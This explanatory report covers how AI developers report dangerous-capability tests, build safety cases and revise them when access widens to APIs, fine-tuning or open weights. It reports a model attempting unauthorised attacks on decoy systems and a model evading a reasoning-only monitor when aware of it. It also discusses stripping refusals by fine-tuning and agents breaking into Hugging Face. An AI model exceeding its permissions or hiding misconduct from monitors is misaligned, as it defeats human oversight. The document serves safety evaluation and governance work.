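| Account security | Attackers steal an approved account | Testers try to take over accounts and fail |
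| Contracts and attestations | Approved users break the rules | The developer finds breaches and enforces the terms |
| Monitoring and logs | Someone misuses an approved account | Staff catch planted misuse before it could do harm |

Speed is especially important for monitoring. A filter can block an exploit before the user sees it, whereas staff reading a log may find it only after the user has a copy. Suspending the account then prevents further misuse of the model, but the user still has the exploit. A developer that replaces a filter with logging should therefore measure how quickly its staff notice misuse, as well as how often.

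The number of users matters too. Let n be the number of approved accounts, q the chance that someone misuses a given account in a year, and d the share of misused accounts that the developer stops in time. The expected number of misused accounts that it fails to stop is:

n × q × (1 − d)

Suppose a programme has 200 accounts, 1% of them are misused each year, and the developer stops 80% of those in time. The developer would fail to stop an average of 0.4 misused accounts a year. With 10,000 accounts and the same rates, that average would be 20. The rates may also get worse as the programme grows, because the developer knows later applicants less well and its staff have more activity to review. A good record with a few alpha testers is therefore limited evidence that a much larger programme would do as well, even if the model stays the same.

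Vetting users also does not stop a model from taking harmful actions they never asked for. OpenAI tested for such actions using decoy systems that the model had no permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra made no attempts. OpenAI still monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, including when approved users run it.

How many attacks a monitor catches can depend on what it checks and whether the model knows about it. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoys and recorded which attacks its monitors caught. A monitor that checked only the model's written reasoning caught every attack when the model hadn't been told about it, but substantially fewer when the model knew it was there. A monitor that also checked the model's actions caught every attack. Developers that lift other safeguards should therefore record actions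 as well as reasoning, and test their monitoring on a model that knows about it.

TechRadar reports that approved partners can build OpenAI's less restricted models into products and services for their own clients. Checking a partner's identity reveals little about those clients, so either OpenAI or the partner has to vet them too. Before approving such an arrangement, OpenAI could open a client account under a false identity and see what it can do with the model.

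## How model cards and safety cases state the test conditions

Anyone reusing an old test result, or checking whether a developer was right to reuse it, depends on what the testers wrote down. Developers usually publish this in a model card, also called a system card or model report, when they release the model. If the card gives a score without the test conditions, readers can't tell which access regimes the score covers.

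### What a reader needs to know

Every score comes from testing one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, which may differ from the copy the company released. For example, OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss covers a near-final checkpoint, while the model card covers the released model. This may explain why their results on the simulated networks differ.

A reader also needs to know whether the model's own refusals were active and whether there were filters and monitoring around it. The card should list these separately, not under a single entry for "safeguards", because someone who downloads the weights avoids the filters immediately but still has to remove the refusals. The card should also state whether the testers trained the model further, since people with the weights can do so, and if they did, give the subject, the data and the amount of training.

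Tools and effort also affect the score. The card should list the software around the model, the number of attempts at each task, the computing power allowed for each answer and the time the testers spent improving their methods. It should also describe the attacker the developer had in mind and that attacker's access to the model, because a student with the weights can do some things that a well-funded criminal group with only a chat window can't.

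Results from outside testers need the same details, plus how much access and time the developer gave them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access that developers could cite as shorthand. At the lowest level, testers send prompts, read the answers and get minimal information about the model. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internals, and the highest gives full access, including fine-tuning, along with comprehensive information. Even if the testers were skilled, a low score at the lowest level is weak evidence about what people could do with the model if its weights were open.

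### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a reporting standard that covers most of this list. McCaslin and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The first version applies only to benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

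| Condition | What STREAM requires |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The versions tested and whether any matches the deployed model. If none does, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Refusals and outside safeguards | The safeguards active in each test and whether testers tried to get around them. Full credit requires an account of how hard they tried |
| Fine-tuning | A description of any fine-tuning for the test, with the dataset for full credit |
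| Tools | Whether the model had tools or a scaffold |
| Effort | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, with limits on time and output for full credit |
| Assumed attacker | The type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI abilities that would help |

A developer must state whether the model had tools or a scaffold, but has to describe fine-tuning only if it did some. A report can therefore comply without mentioning fine-tuning, leaving readers to infer from the list of methods that there was none. When describing the attacker, the developer doesn't have to state what access the attacker has to the model either. Both omissions matter a great deal when a developer later considers publishing the weights.

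STREAM more helpfully asks for results under different conditions, such as with and without safeguards, or a statement that the developer ran no such comparison. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% when testers also give it more computing power and keep the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first score would underestimate the model by about 16 points.

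Testing with and without safeguards can also expose a faulty test. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the o1 model scored higher with safeguards than without them. Training the version without safeguards to comply may have damaged it slightly. When that happens, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

The standard measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test if it described the test fully enough for others to see the problem.

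McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM as evaluation methods improved. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later, separate scheme, covers access in more detail. It asks developers to state the release context and any access constraints, and to add caveats when the results come from a model version other than the released one. It also asks how they handle tests that they ran but did not report, because a developer could otherwise publish only the version of a test on which its model looked safest.

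### What developers disclose

In its April 2026 report on Muse Spark, Meta summarises its results in a two-part scorecard. Most of the scores are for the model with the refusals it learned in training, but without outside guardrails or the assistant's instructions. Asterisks mark four refusal tests that Meta ran on the deployed system instead.

The 98.0% refusal rate on biological requests is marked with an asterisk, so it applies to Meta AI with all its protections, not to the July API or a downloaded model. Even for the assistant, Meta warns that results apply only around the time of launch, because it may update the system often.

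Meta AI's extra protections made a large difference on some tests and very little on others. The model alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions in chat, while Meta AI refused 30.3% in its default mode and 17.6% when it reasoned for longer. Attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against Meta AI. Readers therefore can't estimate one set of results by applying a standard adjustment to the other.

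Meta also made a helpful-only version to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but the scorecard shows results for the ordinary version. Readers have to check the detailed account of each test to see which version Meta used. The report is clearer about fine-tuning. Meta states that it did no malicious fine-tuning and explains why, so readers know that the low cyber scores don't apply to an open-weight release.

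Comparisons with competitors' models also depend on test conditions. Meta left out chemical and biological scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model refused too often. It took Claude's score on the Cybench hacking challenges from Anthropic's model card, and that score covers 37 of the 40 challenges that Muse Spark attempted.

In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states which biology tests used an earlier version of the model and says it expected the two versions to have similar abilities. That might earn full credit under STREAM, which accepts a brief description of how the versions differ. Running both versions on the same test would have been more convincing.

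xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports evaluations of the two versions available to customers, one through an API and one on the web. Because these versions may refuse requests, readers need to check whether refusals contributed to each low score before applying it to anyone with fewer restrictions.

Google's published test results for Gemini 1.5 did not cover all the forms of access it sold. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Google tested for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. But it let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

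Few studies have measured disclosure systematically. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports against the STREAM standard, which came out later. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

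None of the three companies fully described its elicitation or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. These are two of the most important details for deciding whether a result still holds. But of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were each partly met by at least one company, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other.

Reed and colleagues also show how leaving out a detail about a test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

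The sample is small, and all three authors had helped write STREAM. They let the companies comment on the ratings before finalising them, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. The results are a fair description of good practice in early 2025 but can't show what developers do now.

Documentation is less detailed for open models in general. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% included any fields specifically about safety. Since a safety field may contain only a general warning, the share that gives full test conditions could be much lower.

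### Safety cases

A model card reports results, but the developer still has to explain why those results justify a release. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence and stated assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Under a standard definition, the developer must show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

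How users can access an AI model is part of its operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the typical setting as widespread deployment in which many people can use the system in an open-ended way. That description fits both a chat product and published weights, so a developer needs to be more specific about what users can do.

Safety cases for misuse usually depend on either an inability argument or a safeguards argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do enough harm even without safeguards. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that the safeguards stop people from using that ability. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction in Google DeepMind's approach to misuse.

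### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with a specific threat, such as a person with technical skills but no security expertise using the model to attack critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the model could make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

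Testers can't try attacks on real infrastructure, so they use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. They set the threshold at apprentice level. The developer has to show that the model scored below the threshold, that success on the challenges is a good indicator of success in a real attack, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

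How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones they want the best known methods, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on specialist data. A safety case about novices using a chat product may therefore need much stronger tests before the developer publishes the weights, even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

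Goemans and colleagues also list the ways each claim could fail, which they call defeaters. For example, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws, or attackers might keep their best methods secret. Setting the threshold conservatively accounts for some of this.

The inability argument also depends on hosting to deal with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of and so nobody can test for. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when threats change, and take the model offline in an emergency. Monitoring and withdrawal no longer work well once the weights are public, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers of open models work harder to anticipate future threats.

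### The safeguards argument

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hosted assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its developer argues that the safeguards make misuse too slow for most novices. To measure this, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long the team spends getting around the safeguards. A separate team tests how much time attackers lose when the developer bans their accounts.

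The developer then uses these times to estimate how far the safeguards reduce the risk. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards, then:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards, an attacker who keeps going reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and a novice makes five a day, so the attack takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 80. If half of would-be attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 5% would keep going for 80, the safeguards cut the number who make all 100 requests by 90%.

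If the developer publishes the weights and someone shares a copy with the refusals removed, an attacker might find that copy in a day. The attack would then take 21 days instead of 80, and the safeguards would have lost nearly all their effect. The red team's results may have been accurate, but they no longer apply, because the attacker doesn't have to get past the refusals.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the developer can repair its safeguards after release. In one simulation, someone discovers a way around all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays below that level. But they acknowledge that one month would be too slow for attacks that take only a few days. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so the three months isn't a forecast for a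 real system.

The table shows what each argument needs when access widens.

| Change | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product to API | Tests with tools and automation at least as good as customers can build | New attacks through the API, and a new check of bans and monitoring |
| Fewer safeguards for approved users | Little change if the tests ran without the safeguards | A separate argument about vetting and monitoring these users |
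| Hosted fine-tuning | Low scores after adversarial fine-tuning | Evidence that outside safeguards still work on tuned models whose refusals have weakened |
| Open weights | Low scores after adversarial fine-tuning, and an allowance for future methods and threats | Fails, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't ban them or repair their copies |

One model may need both an inability argument and a safeguards argument, as Muse Spark did in April for its cyber rating and its chemical and biological rating. If later tests show that an inability argument has failed, the developer can rely on safeguards instead, but only while it hosts the model.

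*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing results with and without safeguards. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, offering it through an API may be acceptable, but publishing its weights would not be. The developer would need highly reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

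In other safety-critical industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Clymer and colleagues apply this idea by having the red team keep attacking the assistant after launch, using any new methods that appear online. The developer then updates its risk estimate and strengthens the safeguards before the risk becomes unacceptable.

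Goemans and colleagues propose a written procedure for revising a safety case when circumstances change. The procedure would be most useful if the developer recorded which claims depend on which form of access. Before opening a fine-tuning service, staff could then look up every claim that assumes customers can't change the weights. They wouldn't need to revisit evidence that doesn't depend on access, such as evidence about whether the test questions resemble real attacks.

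After openly releasing a model, a developer can still update the safety case to warn governments and other companies, but can no longer restrict the model.

### Writing a scoped conclusion

When Meta released Llama 3.1, it reported in one sentence that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* criticises this sentence because readers can't tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards.

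The Muse Spark report has enough detail to turn a short conclusion into a more useful one. In April, Meta rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower". A version that also stated its scope could read:

Meta rates Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower when people can use it only through Meta AI, not an API. Meta bases this rating mainly on the model's limited ability. With its trained refusals active and no outside filters, the model solved 65.4% of 40 Cybench challenges in single attempts and none of 10 multi-stage attack scenarios. Meta gave the model tools and a scaffold but did not fine-tune it for attacks, because Meta assumed attackers would not have the weights. Meta must review the rating if it updates the model, opens an API or adds powerful tools. The rating does not cover customer fine-tuning or open weights, which require new tests of the model after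 adversarial fine-tuning.

The facts in this version are spread over several sections of Meta's report, but the last two sentences are new. Those two sentences would have applied by July, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened an API. A complete version would also state how often the model refused during the tests, which Meta covers in an appendix.

The list of changes that void a result should be specific, because developers would soon ignore one that included every small update. A redesigned chat window or a stricter filter doesn't affect what the model can do, but a higher limit on how much the model can reason might. An argument that relies on safeguards would need a different list, since even a small change to a filter could let attackers through.

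### Security and cost

Developers can reasonably withhold some details. A full description of a filter could help people evade it, and a test question about a real pathogen could be dangerous. Meta, for example, does not describe all of its chemical and biological safeguards, to keep them effective, but it still tells readers which results come from the deployed system.

Most of the conditions in the list are much less sensitive than that. A developer can say that testers suppressed a model's refusals without explaining how, and most attackers already know this is possible. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose safely, because the best prompts and training data could help an attacker and may also be valuable to competitors. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out the sensitive details of these methods if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and publicly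 confirms the relevant facts.

Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider with access to a model's classifiers could learn how to get past them, and that leaked information would help attackers. They recommend precautions that other industries use, including temporary accounts, logs of what each tester does and secure rooms for reading documents. They also suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate with outside testers, which would reduce the demands on other staff.

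Writing down the conditions takes little work compared with running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their STREAM criteria, found that many needed only a few sentences, and supply a three-page template. Extra tests, such as a round of adversarial fine-tuning, take more work, but STREAM doesn't require them. A small developer can comply by stating that it ran no comparison under other conditions and explaining why, which at least stops readers from assuming that it did.

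Outside confirmation is useful only if it is specific. METR's review of gpt-oss disclosed the terms under which METR worked, so readers could judge how independent the review was. They couldn't have judged this from a bare statement that experts had reviewed the tests. Outside reviewers should state which version they examined, what access they had and for how long, even when they can't describe the methods.

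## Rules that require new tests when access changes

Most rules on dangerous capability tests apply when a developer releases a new model or makes an existing one much more capable. Fewer apply when the model stays the same but its users can do more with it. OpenAI has a rule written for that situation. Anthropic's policy and the rules in the European Union and California deal with it less directly.

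### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. Such deployments include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding major features. Publishing an old model's weights can therefore require new tests even if OpenAI hasn't altered the model.

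A release invalidates the old results only if the change makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The Safeguards Report is the easier of the two to judge. OpenAI suggests three claims about malicious users that a report might make: they can't get past the model's refusals, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. All three fail once anyone can download the weights. Hosted fine-tuning mainly threatens the first claim, because OpenAI can still monitor its customers and choose who they are.

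It is harder to tell whether a Capabilities Report still applies, because that depends on how much the new users could raise the model's score. OpenAI may not know this until it has fine-tuned the model or a closely related one. The "plausible chance" wording helps because OpenAI can skip new tests for a model far below the threshold but not for one just under it.

If the framework applies, OpenAI runs its automated evaluations before deployment, with elicitation suited to the new form of access. A board committee oversees leadership's decision. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the evaluations in each risk area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. OpenAI doesn't define "major deployment", so it could open a fine-tuning service for an older model without publishing anything new.

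OpenAI has a looser rule for models derived from its earlier ones. If it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below High, or uses that model to train a smaller one, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is less predictable because it could mean teaching a model a company's house style or training it on hundreds of hacking exercises.

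The framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the other developer's model has open weights, almost any hosted product will meet this last condition, so the main constraint is the judgement about overall risk. If OpenAI wanted to publish weights too, the condition would be very hard to meet, because neither company could enforce safeguards on downloaded copies.

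In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which says the company "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The measures it describes concern OpenAI's own research. For example, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, not just training and evaluations, once it decided that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced no new rule about customers' access.

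In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 version. The wording on fine-tuning and weights therefore still applied, although OpenAI had written it for less capable models.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies mainly on scheduled reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. It publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

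Neither trigger covers a decision to offer fine-tuning, lift a filter or publish the weights of a model that Anthropic has already analysed. The policy deals with such changes through its rules on safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

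The public may learn of a change long after it happens. A Risk Report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic relaxed a safeguard just after the date a report covers, the public might wait about seven months for an explanation. Anthropic can publish sooner, as it did with its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the policy doesn't require a new analysis for each change.

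The policy is stricter once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous requests and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. Anthropic can lift the filters for an approved researcher and still comply, but it couldn't enforce these protections if it published the model's weights.

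Anthropic recommends that developers of such models across the industry make a strong argument that neither their products nor "theft of model weights" will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who steals the weights can do everything that someone who downloads them can. A developer that argues thieves can't get the weights would have to drop that argument before publishing them.

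Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any deployment plans that depend on it. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

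The policy is voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". An outsider who suspects that a change in access has undermined an old result would therefore depend largely on what Anthropic chose to measure and publish.

A regular schedule can catch what OpenAI's list of changes might miss when a company relaxes its safeguards in many small steps. Each step may be too small to count as significant, but a review every few months can compare the total change with what testers originally assumed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that misaligned behaviour is less likely to lead to catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. Anthropic would need to revisit that claim if it gave outside users many more tools or much weaker monitoring.

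Meta's promise of additional reports if it released Muse Spark in substantially different ways did depend on access, but it covered only that model.

### European and Californian rules

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers comply with it. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). In it, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

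For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI will update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples of what could trigger an update: further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The examples don't include open weights or customer fine-tuning, but the general condition should cover both if OpenAI's original argument depended on refusals, monitoring or bans.

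OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception is weak on access, because the same model can become more dangerous when people can download it. OpenAI would miss this if it checked only for changes in the model, so it would have to notice the problem under its general test.

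OpenAI has another requirement that could close much of that gap. When it accepts a model's risks, it must document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". This would serve the same purpose as a safety case that records which claims depend on the form of access. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions, although outsiders could use them to check whether a later release was consistent with the original tests.

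According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code recognises that developers will struggle to monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Warnings can help a hospital or software company use a model safely, but they won't deter someone who wants to misuse it.

The code's approach to securing unreleased weights includes a comparison with open models. A framework from METR (2025), organised around the code's requirements, limits the duty to models at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market. This limit makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free one. It also means each stronger open release can remove the duty to protect some weaker closed models, even if nobody has tested the open model thoroughly.

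California's law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It is unclear whether this covers publishing the weights of a model that customers already use through an API. A company that gives a model extra safety training before releasing its weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, may have created a substantially modified version. Publishing the identical weights may increase the risk more, even though it changes the model less.

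These rules also set a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far less than the severe harm defined in the Preparedness Framework. Yet OpenAI describes the second of its three capability tiers for biological and chemical threats in almost the same words as its High threshold. A model could fail to meet that description and still help someone kill more than 50 people, so a below-High result doesn't by itself show that the model's risk is below the legal threshold.

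The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | What the developer publishes | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant change in deployment, including fine-tuning or open weights, if old reports no longer apply | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Tests and reasoning for major deployments | Voluntary |
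| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A set schedule, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, with redactions | Voluntary |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Evidence that materially undermines the basis for accepting the risks | OpenAI, with oversight by its Irish company's board | A summary of its framework, and test details in system cards | The code is voluntary, the AI Act is law |
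| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer | A transparency report | Law |

Writing in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable nationwide rules in the United States specifically for open weights. President Trump had rescinded an earlier executive order on safety standards and reporting by AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a risk management framework that could apply to open models, but following it was voluntary.

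### One model under two policies

Suppose a company offers a model only through an API, with its refusals and filters on. In the company's only biology test, the model solves 4 of 100 tasks, below the capability threshold of 45. The company now wants to publish the weights. It doesn't know that the model would solve 40 tasks with its refusals suppressed and 48 after fine-tuning, as in the earlier invented example.

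If the company followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it would already have tested a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so it would know about the score of 40. It would have to test again because the proposed release is one of the changes OpenAI names, and a model five tasks short of the threshold has a plausible chance of reaching it. Because the company planned to publish the weights, the new tests should include fine-tuning, and the company would then find the score of 48.

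The Safety Advisory Group could then find that the open model had crossed the threshold. To release the weights, the company would need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk from people who held them, and it would struggle to show that any safeguards could do so. The group could recommend a different form of access, such as keeping the model on the API. The score of 40 would still support that choice if API users could not train the model or improve its performance with better tools.

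If fine-tuning had raised the score only to 42, the group could have recommended no further action. OpenAI's rule requires a test suited to the new access but doesn't set a safety margin, so the company would have to decide whether a margin of three tasks was enough to allow for what its testers had missed.

Under Anthropic's policy, the proposal wouldn't trigger a separate analysis, because the model is no more capable than before. The Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to approve a deployment decision that depended on the risk assessment, and the company would have to make a strong attempt to keep the change from significantly increasing risk. A careful officer would ask for an adversarial fine-tuning test before approving the release. If the test showed that the model could significantly help novices make biological weapons, the company would have to keep its filters and access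 controls, so it couldn't openly release the weights.

But the policy doesn't specify that test. A less careful company could rely on the score of 40, publish the weights and explain the change in its next Risk Report. By then it couldn't withdraw the weights. Anthropic wrote the policy for its own business of serving models to customers, so it had less reason to plan for open releases. Another developer that copied the policy would need to add a rule for them.

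### Changes made by other people

All of these triggers depend on the original developer doing or learning something. If a biology company retrained a published model and released the new version, as in the case METR raised about gpt-oss, the original developer might never hear of it. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it will watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it could do little if a reassessment gave a worse result for a model it had already published.

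Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. They also warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect accidental damage to a model's safety training. A person who doesn't know their version is less safe has no reason to report it.

European rules put some duties on people who modify models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

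One third of the original computing is a high threshold for the changes that matter here. For the larger gpt-oss model, that much computing would cost about $1.4 million at two dollars per processor hour, thousands of times what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing a Llama 2 model's refusals. Even a much more serious attempt to improve gpt-oss at biology could stay under the limit. The high threshold does protect the thousands of people who make small, harmless changes from legal duties they couldn't meet. A better rule for dangerous capabilities would also consider the subject of the training and what the modified model can do.

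The rules leave a similar gap for hosted fine-tuning, but it is easier to close. OpenAI's rule for derived models covers only those OpenAI makes itself, so it doesn't set when customers' models should be tested. Requiring a full assessment of each customer's model would make the service impractical, but a rule could require the short tests suggested earlier, at least when the training data or later use looked suspicious.

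### Proposals for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose basing how open a model is on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. Developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could effectively mitigate its risks. Safety institutes and outside experts would define the thresholds and assess the models. Governments would set policy and prepare society for misuse.

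Their main argument is that companies now make these decisions by different standards. One company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 with open weights and no public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing an assessment.

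A tiered system would also avoid treating all open models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Adversarially fine-tuning every small model would be expensive and reveal little. Regulators could reserve the most intensive tests for models that came near a threshold in cheaper tests, as long as the cheaper tests also ran with refusals suppressed.

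The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what counts as credible evidence. For open weights, the evidence would usually have to be a low score after serious fine-tuning, because safeguards rarely hold. Some capable models would then stay closed indefinitely, and people who see open access as a protection against concentrated power would object.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for common international standards for both open and closed models. OpenAI wants them to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and a baseline for technical safeguards. When access to a model changes, such a standard could require testers to do at least what the new users will be able to do, and it could exempt models far below the threshold.

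An agreement between countries would matter more for open models than for hosted ones, because a model published in one country is soon available everywhere. Governments had made little progress toward one by mid-2025. At the Paris summit that February, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the risks of advanced models, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed.
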